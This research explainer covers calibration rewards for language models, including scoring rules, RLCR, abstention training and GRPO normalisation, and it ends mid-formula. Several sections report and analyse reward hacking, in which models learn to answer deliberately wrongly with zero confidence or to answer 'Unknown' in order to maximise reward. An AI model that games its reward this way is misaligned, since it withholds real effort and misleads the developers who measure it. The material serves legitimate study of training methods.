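An evaluation of abstention training needs several figures to show whether calibration improved:

- Coverage and selective accuracy, before and after training. A change in either can move ECE on answered questions, and a very low coverage leaves few answers to measure.
- ECE under a named convention, with the source of the confidence and the prompt used to obtain it. If the evaluator counts abstentions as zero-confidence errors, ECE on answered questions should appear beside it.
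- Forced-answer ECE and accuracy on the same questions, for the starting model, the abstention-trained model and a copy trained on correctness alone. Accuracy is essential, since Tan and colleagues obtained an ECE below 0.01 from models that got fewer than 1% of questions right. If the other models can also abstain, they should receive the same instruction not to.
- AUROC on those forced answers, because *CALIBER* (2026) notes that methods which improve only ECE or only AUROC can make the other worse. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* follows the same principle when it compares ways of scoring a fixed model's answers: it calculates AUROC and the Brier score on one shared set of candidate answers, before any method withholds some of them.

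## How does rewarding accurate confidence lower calibration error?

Damani and colleagues' abstention-trained model still had an ECE of 0.31 when it had to answer every question. A calibration reward targets stated confidence directly, by shrinking as that confidence gets further from the result. At best, this training has lowered ECE to 0.02–0.03 on the kind of questions the model trained on, with little or no loss of accuracy. Other models trained in the same way had ECEs between 0.09 and 0.23.

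### Scoring rules that pay for the true probability

A grader can tell the model whether an answer was right, but not how likely it was to be right. A proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best thing to state anyway. If the model has probability q of being right and states confidence c, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − q)² is zero only when c = q, so the expected score is lowest when the model states its true probability. A misstatement of 0.1 raises the expected score by 0.01, and one of 0.3 raises it by 0.09.

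Not every penalty for inaccurate confidence lowers calibration error. Suppose a model states confidence c, has probability q of being right, and is penalized by the absolute difference between c and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The expected penalty is q + c(1 − 2q), which falls as c rises whenever q is above 0.5. A model with a 60% chance of being right would therefore minimize its expected penalty by stating 100%.

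The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. A right answer earns ln c and a wrong one ln(1 − c). The expected reward, q ln c + (1 − q) ln(1 − c), is also highest at c = q, where its slope, q/c − (1 − q)/(1 − c), is zero. The two rules differ most in how they treat near-certainty:

| Stated confidence | Brier penalty if right | Brier penalty if wrong | Log penalty if right | Log penalty if wrong |
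|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

For a wrong answer, raising confidence from 0.9 to 0.999 adds only 0.19 to the Brier penalty but triples the log penalty. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit, so developers who train with it have to cap it.

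### How RLCR combines correctness and confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The prompt asks for four labelled parts in a fixed order: the reasoning, the final answer, an analysis of what might be wrong or ambiguous, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The longer version of the prompt, which they used for HotpotQA, tells the model to name specific doubts in the analysis and not to suggest corrections. The reward is

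reward = result − (c − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.5, while a wrong one earns −0.81 at 0.9 and −0.25 at 0.5. A separate format reward encourages the model to include every part in the right order.

Suppose the model gets a question right half the time, and training samples one response of each of these four kinds. The mean reward is 0.17. Damani and colleagues subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, because they think this may help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. The advantages are then:

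| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.82 | +0.58 |
| Wrong answer | −0.98 | −0.42 |
| Sum | −0.16 | +0.16 |

Training reinforces both right answers and discourages both wrong ones, but on balance it makes a confidence of 0.9 less likely and 0.5 more likely. If the model were right three times in four, 0.9 would earn a higher average reward than 0.5 (0.54 against 0.50). The model is never told its true success rate, but training on repeated samples moves its stated confidence towards that rate.

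The reward also favors the answer most likely to be correct. If an answer has probability q of being correct and the model reports q as its confidence, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q², which rises with q. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward favors both accurate confidence and the answer most likely to be correct. They also show that the log score can fail to favor that answer because its penalty is unbounded.

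The researchers trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model for one pass through each dataset, sampling 32 responses per question. For HotpotQA, they counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference. For mathematics, they filtered the Big-Math collection of more than 250,000 problems down to 15,000. They kept only problems with numerical answers, to limit errors by the automatic checker that can destabilise training, and removed any that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more than 70% of the time.

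### Results on HotpotQA and mathematics

The table compares RLCR with correctness-only training and with two ways of adding confidence scores to the correctness-only model after training. One is a probe, a linear model that takes that model's final-layer activations as input. The other is a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicts from the question and the full response whether the answer is right. The mathematics figures are averages over three test sets.

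| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness only + probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Correctness only + classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
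| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | – | – | – | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

RLCR had almost the same accuracy as correctness-only training on both subjects, so its lower ECE must come from reporting different confidence levels. On HotpotQA, an ECE of 0.03 is about as low as the test can measure, because with 1,000 questions spread over several bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly that size by chance.

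Most of the improvement came from removing general overconfidence. If the correctness-only model had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer, its Brier score would have fallen from 0.37 to about 0.23. RLCR's score was 0.21, so distinguishing likely correct answers from likely wrong ones accounts for only a small part of the gain. RLCR's confidence still ranged from 0 to 1, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8, whereas the correctness-only model nearly always stated more than 0.9.

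Damani and colleagues also sampled many answers to the same question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA, RLCR's sums clustered around 1.

The classifier does nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, and on mathematics it matches RLCR's ECE and ranks answers better. This makes sense because Damani and colleagues trained the classifier with cross-entropy, which is equivalent to the log score. Accurate confidence therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning. RLCR's advantage is that one model produces both the answer and the confidence, while the classifier requires training and running a second large model.

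On mathematics, RLCR's analyses often didn't refer to particular steps in the solution. Damani and colleagues therefore briefly fine-tuned the model before RLCR training, using 500 solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the classifier, but lowered accuracy on other subjects.

The size of the benefit depends on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.36 after correctness-only training and 0.23 after RLCR, so most of the error remained. AUROC after RLCR was only 0.58 for both models, which means their confidence scores were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

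Tan and colleagues independently tested the same reward on models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters. On Big-Math, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was well calibrated after training with this reward but overconfident after training with a reward for correctness alone. The two versions' accuracy differed by no more than about 1 percentage point on easy, medium and hard problems.

### Reward or written analysis?

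RLCR rewards accurate confidence and also makes the model write about its doubts first. To separate their effects, Damani and colleagues tested the correctness-only model and the RLCR model on HotpotQA with and without this written analysis.

| Training | Analysis at test time | Accuracy | ECE | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 |
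| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 |
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 |

Adding the analysis lowered the correctness-only model's ECE by only 0.03, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, so RLCR's reward accounts for most of the difference. Leaving out the analysis also shortened responses by more than half.

However, the RLCR model without analysis had practised writing analyses throughout training. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need to write one for every question, but it doesn't show that training without analyses would have worked as well.

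To test whether the analyses contain useful information, Damani and colleagues trained some classifiers to predict correctness from the RLCR model's responses, with the confidence number removed, and others from the responses of the model rewarded only for correctness, which had no analysis. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR responses, but at 7 billion parameters the two did about equally well. The larger classifier could apparently find the same signs of error in the solution itself, so the analysis may mainly make them easier to use.

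### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score as the reward, without a written analysis. The model first answers a question, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The answer stays fixed during the second step, and PPO training updates the model only on the confidence, so the model can't raise its reward by changing its answer.

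The capped log score treats a confidence of 0 as 0.001 and a confidence of 10 as 0.999. Even with this cap, stating 10 has a higher expected reward than stating 9 only if the chance of being right is above about 98%. Under the Brier score, the threshold would be 95%.

During training on TriviaQA, an answer counted as right if it overlapped enough with a reference answer. For Llama 3 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.346 to 0.023 while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. This is unusually direct evidence that the reward changed stated confidence, because neither higher accuracy nor a different selection of questions can explain the fall. The model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more before training, and used a wider range that included low values afterwards.

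The same method left more error in other models. The table also gives the ECE of a probe trained on each model's internal activations.

| Model | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after | Probe ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.68 → 0.88 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.56 → 0.86 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.099 |
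| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.019 |

After training, Qwen2.5 3B had the best AUROC but also the highest ECE: it ranked its answers well, but its stated confidence still didn't match its accuracy. Perfect calibration would have earned a higher reward, so training evidently did not reach the best policy. Because the ranking was good, recalibrating the stated confidence on a separate set of questions would probably remove much of the remaining error.

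The probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every model, though for Llama 3 8B the difference is within the margin of error. The comparison is approximate because the probe was tested on answers to a different prompt. For Qwen2.5 3B, only 25% of those answers were right, compared with 42% of the answers with stated confidence.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on QAMPARI, whose questions have several right answers, and had it state a confidence for each answer it listed. ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082, with accuracy nearly unchanged at about 25%. Training on TriviaQA also lowered ECE on medical exam questions, from 0.448 to 0.115, but not on CommonsenseQA, where it rose slightly from 0.282 to 0.293.

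### A range of error penalties in one reward

The reward used in RLCR can be built entirely from penalties for wrong answers. Under the earlier rule, the model withholds an answer when its stated confidence, c, is below a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, a withheld answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), the error penalty that makes t the answering threshold.

Now apply every threshold from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average of the rewards, giving threshold t the weight 2(1 − t). These weights add up to 1 over the whole range. Thresholds above c contribute nothing, because the rule withholds the answer there. What remains is

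right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

RLCR gives a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² = 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. This is identical to the average of the threshold rewards weighted by 2(1 − t), where t is the threshold. Wu and colleagues get the same formula from an equal-weight average because they first rescale the reward at each threshold, and their rescaling already includes the factor 2(1 − t).

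The derivation also shows why many penalties can shape confidence when one can't. At threshold t, answering has an expected value of (q − t)/(1 − t), or 2(q − t) after weighting by 2(1 − t). If q is 0.7 and the model states 0.9, it answers at every threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, where the expected value is negative. These losses add up to 0.04. If the model states 0.5, it misses the gains between 0.5 and 0.7, which also add up to 0.04. In general, stating confidence c when the probability of being correct is q loses (c − q)², the same penalty as in the Brier score. A single penalty puts all the weight on one threshold, so changing c affects the reward only if c crosses that threshold. Correctness-only training is the extreme case, with all the weight at t = 0.

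Tan and colleagues prove that if no threshold has a negative weight, stating the true probability is optimal and a better answer never earns less. If every threshold has a positive weight, no other stated probability is optimal. With equal weights on the original penalties, an answer given with confidence c earns c if it is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong.

The log score corresponds to a weight of 1/t. Each threshold then adds a penalty of 1/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which grows without limit as t approaches 1. Under the Brier weights, each threshold adds 2t, which never exceeds 2. The log score therefore has an infinite penalty for wrong answers given with certainty because it gives substantial weight to the strictest thresholds.

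The weighting also affects whether a model is overconfident or underconfident when training falls short of the optimum. Equal weights penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size, while the Brier weights penalize both equally. Tan and colleagues trained models with eight rewards that penalize overconfidence to different degrees. Stronger penalties generally led to less overconfidence, except in one run in which many responses had an invalid format.

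### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues first trained a version with the threshold in the prompt, but the model did not adapt to the threshold. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the averaged reward, using PPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested the model on AIME competition problems and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems. They measured calibration with smoothed ECE, which replaces the bins with a continuous average over nearby confidence values.

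PPO provides another source of confidence by training a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will earn. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. PPO trains the critic by minimising the squared error of its predictions, which in this case is the Brier score, without changing the model's own reward.

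| Test | Source of confidence | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Stated, correctness-only training | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.79 |
| | Stated, Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.90 |
| | Critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024 | Stated, correctness-only training | 70.5% | 0.223 | 0.88 |
| | Stated, Brier reward | 75.5% | 0.032 | 0.96 |
| | Critic | 70.2% | 0.070 | 0.91 |
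| AIME 2025 | Stated, correctness-only training | 60.8% | 0.301 | 0.89 |
| | Stated, Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.077 | 0.95 |
| | Critic | 62.7% | 0.042 | 0.94 |

The Brier reward lowered calibration error on all three tests without lowering accuracy. AUROC was already fairly high after correctness-only training, so the model's confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it was far too high overall. The critic had the lowest calibration error on two of the tests. Wu and colleagues also tried a version of the log reward. Its calibration error was about the same as the Brier reward's on BeyondAIME, at 0.174, and slightly higher than the Brier reward's on the AIME tests. They had to use GRPO to keep training with the log reward stable, so these results don't isolate the effect of changing the reward.

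The paper's main result is that withholding answers below a threshold of stated confidence improves the ratio of right to wrong answers more for the small model than for GPT-5. The paper averages this ratio over all thresholds and compares it with the ratio when the model answers everything. On a logarithmic scale, the gain on BeyondAIME was 0.802 for the small model with the Brier reward and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio rose from about 0.65 to 1.5 for the small model and from about 2.1 to 2.6 for GPT-5. The small model's confidence is more useful for filtering, but GPT-5 still gives more right answers for each wrong one.

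Some of the improvement carried over from mathematics to factual questions. On SimpleQA, training with the Brier reward lowered smoothed ECE from 0.821 to 0.459, although accuracy was about 6% both before and after. An error of 0.459 implies that the trained model's average stated confidence was about 0.5 on questions it nearly always got wrong. The critic's smoothed ECE was 0.665, worse than the Brier-trained model's.

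Wu and colleagues also had the model state a confidence for each step of a solution, although the training data showed only whether the final answer was right. They combined the step confidences into one number and applied the Brier reward to it. A weakness of multiplying them is that ten steps at 80% give an overall confidence of 11%, which may be accurate for a wrong solution even though the model marked no step as especially doubtful. If they take the minimum instead, the overall confidence can be 11% only if the model gives at least one step a confidence of 11%.

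With GPT-5 judging whether each step was right, the untrained model's step confidence had a smoothed ECE of 0.456. Training with the product reduced it to 0.311, and training with the minimum reduced it to 0.258. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower error of 0.130, but 89% of its steps were right, and their accuracy hardly varied with its stated confidence.

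## When does a calibration penalty lower accuracy?

A model that answers every question wrongly with a confidence of 0 has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0, the best possible. RLCR rewards correct answers as well as calibration, and it lowered the accuracy of Damani and colleagues' models by less than 1 point on the tasks they were trained on. With a heavier calibration penalty, a model can earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly than by trying to answer correctly, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking.

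### When giving up earns more than answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and training subtracts k times the Brier score. A model with probability q of being right does best to state q as its confidence, which leaves an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). Its best expected reward for answering is therefore

q − kq(1 − q).

A deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0. With k = 1, as in RLCR, the expected reward for a genuine attempt is q², so an attempt is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. With k = 2, the expected reward is q(2q − 1), which is negative below q = 0.5, so the deliberately wrong answer is better there. If training instead adds the log score to the correctness reward, a genuine attempt is better only above about q = 0.65.

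| Chance of being right | Correctness only | With Brier, k = 1 | With Brier, k = 2 | With log score | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the Brier weight k is above 1, the break-even probability of being correct is 1 − 1/k. An error penalty of λ = k − 1 sets the same threshold, so a Brier weight of 2 discourages answering when that probability is below 0.5, as λ = 1 does. Under the Brier penalty, the model gives up by answering wrongly with zero confidence, which most evaluators would count as an error.

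A model could also sabotage only some of its attempts and lower its confidence to match, but this is never the best choice. The best expected reward is a convex function of q, so it is highest at either the model's best attempt or certain failure. With k = 2, the reward falls as q increases from 0 to 0.25 and then rises. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a small increase in q raises the reward, but certain failure still earns more.

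### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues tested the extreme case by training their correctness-only HotpotQA model further on the Brier score alone. It soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy and ECE were both 0. Another copy kept its accuracy when this reward was applied only to the written analysis and the confidence.

Tan and colleagues found the same collapse in Qwen 2.5 3B. When the reward was the Brier score alone or the log score alone, the model answered at most 0.03% of questions correctly on any test. They then tried rewards that also credit correct answers on four datasets: BigMath, the harder mathematics collection DeepMath-103K, HotpotQA, and HotpotQA-Modified, which removes two of the supplied paragraphs at random. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, split into easy, medium and hard where the dataset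 has all three levels.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 | 66 |
| With Brier, k = 1 | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 | 65 |
| With Brier, k = 2 | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 | 65 |
| With log score, k = 1 | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 | 65 |
| With log score, k ≈ 0.19 | 95 / 74 / 31 | 53 / 41 / 43 | 63 / 42 / 21 | 65 |

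A Brier weight of 2 did no visible harm on BigMath or HotpotQA but made accuracy collapse on DeepMath-103K. On HotpotQA-Modified, it removed about a sixth of the correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. A developer tracking only overall accuracy might miss this selective loss, especially if accuracy on other questions was rising. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

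The break-even points explain much of this pattern. On DeepMath-103K, even the correctness-only model got fewer than half of the questions right overall, so a model that couldn't tell which questions it would get right would earn more at k = 2 by giving up on all of them. On HotpotQA, accuracy was above both break-even points. The break-even points explain the result on the hard BigMath questions less well, because accuracy there stayed at 32%. That group may mix problems the model nearly always solves with problems it never solves, and giving up on the ones it never solves doesn't lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the hacking occurs.

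They trained Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath-103K and HotpotQA-Modified, and Gemma 4 E2B on HotpotQA-Modified only. They report that these results also largely agree with the theory.

Damani and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed with the log reward in one task but not in another. In an artificial task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the Brier reward it predicted 34% of the draws correctly, but with the log reward it gave the invalid answer almost every time and got none right. On HotpotQA, their 7-billion-parameter model kept an accuracy of 59.5% with the log reward. They suggest that whether a model learns to game the reward in this way depends on the data and the model's size.

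A developer may want the model to give up on questions it is unsure of, so a fall in accuracy isn't always a fault. Tan and colleagues suggest deliberately using a hackable reward to control when the model gives up. Their method subtracts constants from the rewards for right and wrong answers, so that the best expected reward is lowest at a chosen probability of being right. This probability differs from the break-even point, below which giving up has a higher expected reward than trying to answer. With the Brier reward, choosing 0.25 gives the same incentives as k = 2 and puts the break-even point at 0.5. In practice, the model may also give up on easy questions, as it did on DeepMath-103K, where the correctness-only version got 53% of them right.

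### Conditions for a reward that can't be gamed

Whether a model can gain reward by giving up depends on f(c) − g(c), where f(c) and g(c) are the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at confidence c. If the model does best by stating q, the true probability that its answer is right, its expected reward is qf(q) + (1 − q)g(q), and the slope of that reward in q is f(q) − g(q). Improving an answer therefore raises the expected reward when a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence.

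Under a proper scoring rule, the reward for a right answer (f) never falls as stated confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer (g) never rises, so the gap between them is smallest near zero confidence. An answer that is more likely to be right therefore never has a lower expected reward, provided that stating the true probability is optimal and that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is near 0. Correctness-only training meets both conditions, even though its reward doesn't depend on stated confidence. To rule out that indifference, the true probability must be the only optimal confidence to state.

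With a Brier weight of k, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k more than a wrong one, so the reward is safe only up to k = 1, the weight RLCR uses. The log score is unsafe at every weight if confidence can come arbitrarily close to 0, because the penalty for a right answer then grows without limit. Tan and colleagues allowed only 101 confidence values, the lowest about 0.005. At a weight of about 0.19, a right answer at that lowest value still earned slightly more than a wrong one, so their version of the log reward did no harm.

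Damani and colleagues' requirement of a bounded score comes from the same inequality. Their reward is a fixed bonus for correctness minus a scoring penalty. At any given confidence, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the bonus. A bounded score guarantees that some finite bonus is large enough, but a particular bonus can still be too small, as a bonus of 1 is for the Brier score with a weight of 2. Tan and colleagues' version is more general because the bonus can vary with confidence, so it also covers rewards built by averaging over answering thresholds.

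Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that training preserves accuracy. The reward that weights every answering threshold equally meets them, but on DeepMath-103K, Qwen 2.5 3B trained with this reward answered only 33%, 23% and 29% of the easy, medium and hard questions correctly, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% after correctness-only training. The conditions describe which policy earns the most reward, but training may stop far from that policy.

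### A larger reward for correctness

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, argue that correctness should carry more weight than the Brier score. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus of α and the Brier weight is 1. If the model's stated confidence stays at c, replacing a wrong answer with a right one adds α and changes the Brier penalty from c² to (1 − c)². The gain is

α − 1 + 2c.

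With α = 1, the gain is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9, 0.2 at 0.1, and zero at 0. A model that always answers incorrectly with a stated confidence of 0 would therefore get no extra reward for small improvements in its answers. Any α above 1 keeps the gain positive at every confidence. With α = 2, it is at least 1.

This doesn't contradict the proof that α = 1 is safe. When accuracy and confidence both equal q, the expected reward is q², so it rises as they rise together. But near q = 0 it rises so slowly that training may not increase accuracy. RLCR has avoided this problem in practice, probably because most models start out overconfident, and a right answer gains the most reward over a wrong one when confidence is high.

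Che and colleagues found that accuracy and the Brier score both improved in their own runs with α = 2. But they read confidence from the model's internal activations, so the runs don't test the effect on stated confidence.

### Rewards that favour overconfidence or underconfidence

Tan and colleagues compared overconfidence and underconfidence using eight rewards, all of which meet the conditions for a reward that can't be gamed. Starting from the overconfident end, the order is correctness-only training, three "Overconfidence" rewards, the Brier reward with k = 1, two "Underconfidence" rewards and the equal-weight reward.

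The table shows how much expected reward a model with a 70% chance of being right loses by stating a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5. Each of these rewards is 1 for a right answer at full confidence and 0 for a wrong answer at zero confidence.

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
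| Brier, k = 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Equal weight | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The rewards differ in strength as well as direction. Overconfidence-1000 penalises overstated and understated confidence so lightly that a model has little incentive to correct either. This may be why Qwen 2.5 3B remained overconfident on BigMath after training with it. The Brier and equal-weight rewards both produced good calibration there.

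The other models and datasets generally followed the predicted order. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath-103K, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the model's incorrectly formatted responses. These lowered its accuracy and so distorted its measured calibration, by their account.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict during training?

Training for accuracy and training for calibration could interfere with each other even when the best policy is both accurate and calibrated. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this happens whenever a model is overconfident. They treat the model's confidence on a question as an average over its possible responses and assume that correct responses tend to have higher confidence. Lowering the average then means making high-confidence responses less likely, which also makes correct ones less likely, whereas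 training for accuracy makes them more likely.

Their derivation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although better answers would also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. It also doesn't describe RLCR well, because RLCR compares each response's confidence with whether that response is correct. At high confidence, the Brier penalty is far larger for a wrong answer than for a right one, so the calibration term favours right answers. Under Che and colleagues' formula with α = 0, the term works against accuracy only when confidence is below 0.5.

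The experiments give stronger evidence that a calibration penalty can lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, RLCR and their own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). DCPO splits each response into a reasoning part and a confidence part, and applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning tokens and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. The table gives average accuracy and ECE over five mathematics tests, as well as accuracy on one easier test and one harder test.

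| Training | Average accuracy | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, token probability | 60.4% | 90.4% | 42.5% | 0.25 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 88.0% | 40.0% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 90.2% | 32.8% | 0.14 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 90.2% | 41.6% | 0.13 |

RLCR's accuracy is 3.9 points lower than one correctness-only result and 0.9 points lower than the other. The two baselines probably differ because of the prompt, since the correctness-only model wasn't trained to state its confidence. If so, the larger figure is the fairer measure of how much the calibration reward lowered accuracy. DCPO's result shows that the model could state its confidence without losing accuracy.

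Most of RLCR's accuracy loss was on the hardest problems. The loss was 0.2 points on MATH-500 and 9.7 points on AIME 2024. Compared with the baseline with stated confidence, the AIME loss was 7.2 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so these gaps amount to two or three problems. But the pattern also appears on programming tests, where RLCR lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 26.7% on LiveCodeBench v5 and only from 94.4% to 93.1% on the much easier HumanEval+.

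This helps reconcile the result with the small losses Damani and colleagues found. On HotpotQA, their own Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 61.8% with RLCR and 62.7% with correctness-only training. The model answers most such questions correctly. On harder questions its calibrated confidence is low, so the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is smaller than under correctness-only training. That would weaken learning on the questions the model most often gets wrong, although none of these studies tests this explanation by varying α on hard problems.

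When Ma and colleagues also trained DCPO without the separation, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.26. This supports separating the two signals, but it doesn't show that the proposed conflict caused the loss. A noisy confidence reward applied to a long chain of reasoning could also have disrupted training. In another version, they kept the separation but judged confidence only against each response's own result, without the group's average accuracy. Accuracy was 58.7%, so separation alone did not fully prevent the loss.

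DCPO's calibration reward isn't a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. It penalises the absolute difference between stated confidence and a target that mixes the group's accuracy with the response's own result. If 60% of a group's responses are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell right responses from wrong ones minimises its expected penalty by stating 0.8, which is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

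Separation doesn't always produce better calibration either. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a Brier reward on only its analysis and confidence, and it was less well calibrated than RLCR. They suggest that it may have had a poor starting point, a copy trained only for correctness.

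## Why can an error penalty teach a model to refuse everything?

An ideal model refuses every question only if its chance of being right never exceeds t = λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the error penalty. But training can make a model refuse even questions it would almost always get right. One cause is specific to GRPO, whose group normalisation discards much of the information about the size of the penalty. The other affects any algorithm that learns from sampled responses, because a model that mostly abstains produces few answers to learn from.

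### How group normalisation hides the size of the penalty

Suppose a model produces eight responses to a question, of which six are wrong and two are abstentions. The table shows the advantages with group normalisation and with only the group mean subtracted.

| Response | Normalised, λ = 1 | Normalised, λ = 9 | Mean subtracted, λ = 1 | Mean subtracted, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | +1.73 | +1.73 | +0.75 | +6.75 |
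| Wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.25 | −2.25 |

With normalisation, a penalty of 9 trains the model exactly as a penalty of 1 does. This happens in any group with only two different rewards. If a share ρ of the responses earn the higher reward, their advantage is

√((1 − ρ)/ρ),

and the advantage of the others is −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Neither expression contains the rewards themselves, because the gap between the two rewards appears in both the numerator and the standard deviation and cancels. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, the advantages are (1 − ρ) and −ρ times the gap, so they grow with the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, which derives the normalised formula, reports that most groups in its training runs had only one or two distinct rewards.

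In groups with all three outcomes, a harsher penalty does have an effect, but an unintended one: training reinforces abstaining almost as strongly as answering correctly. In the earlier group of two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, raising λ from 1 to 9 hardly changes the advantage of a wrong answer, which goes from −0.73 to −0.77. The abstention's advantage rises from +0.44 to +1.15, while a right answer's falls from +1.60 to +1.36.

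### The effective penalty when answers are rare

Once a model abstains most of the time, a typical group contains at most one answer. In a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the average push towards answering is then

P(2q − 1)√(G − 1),

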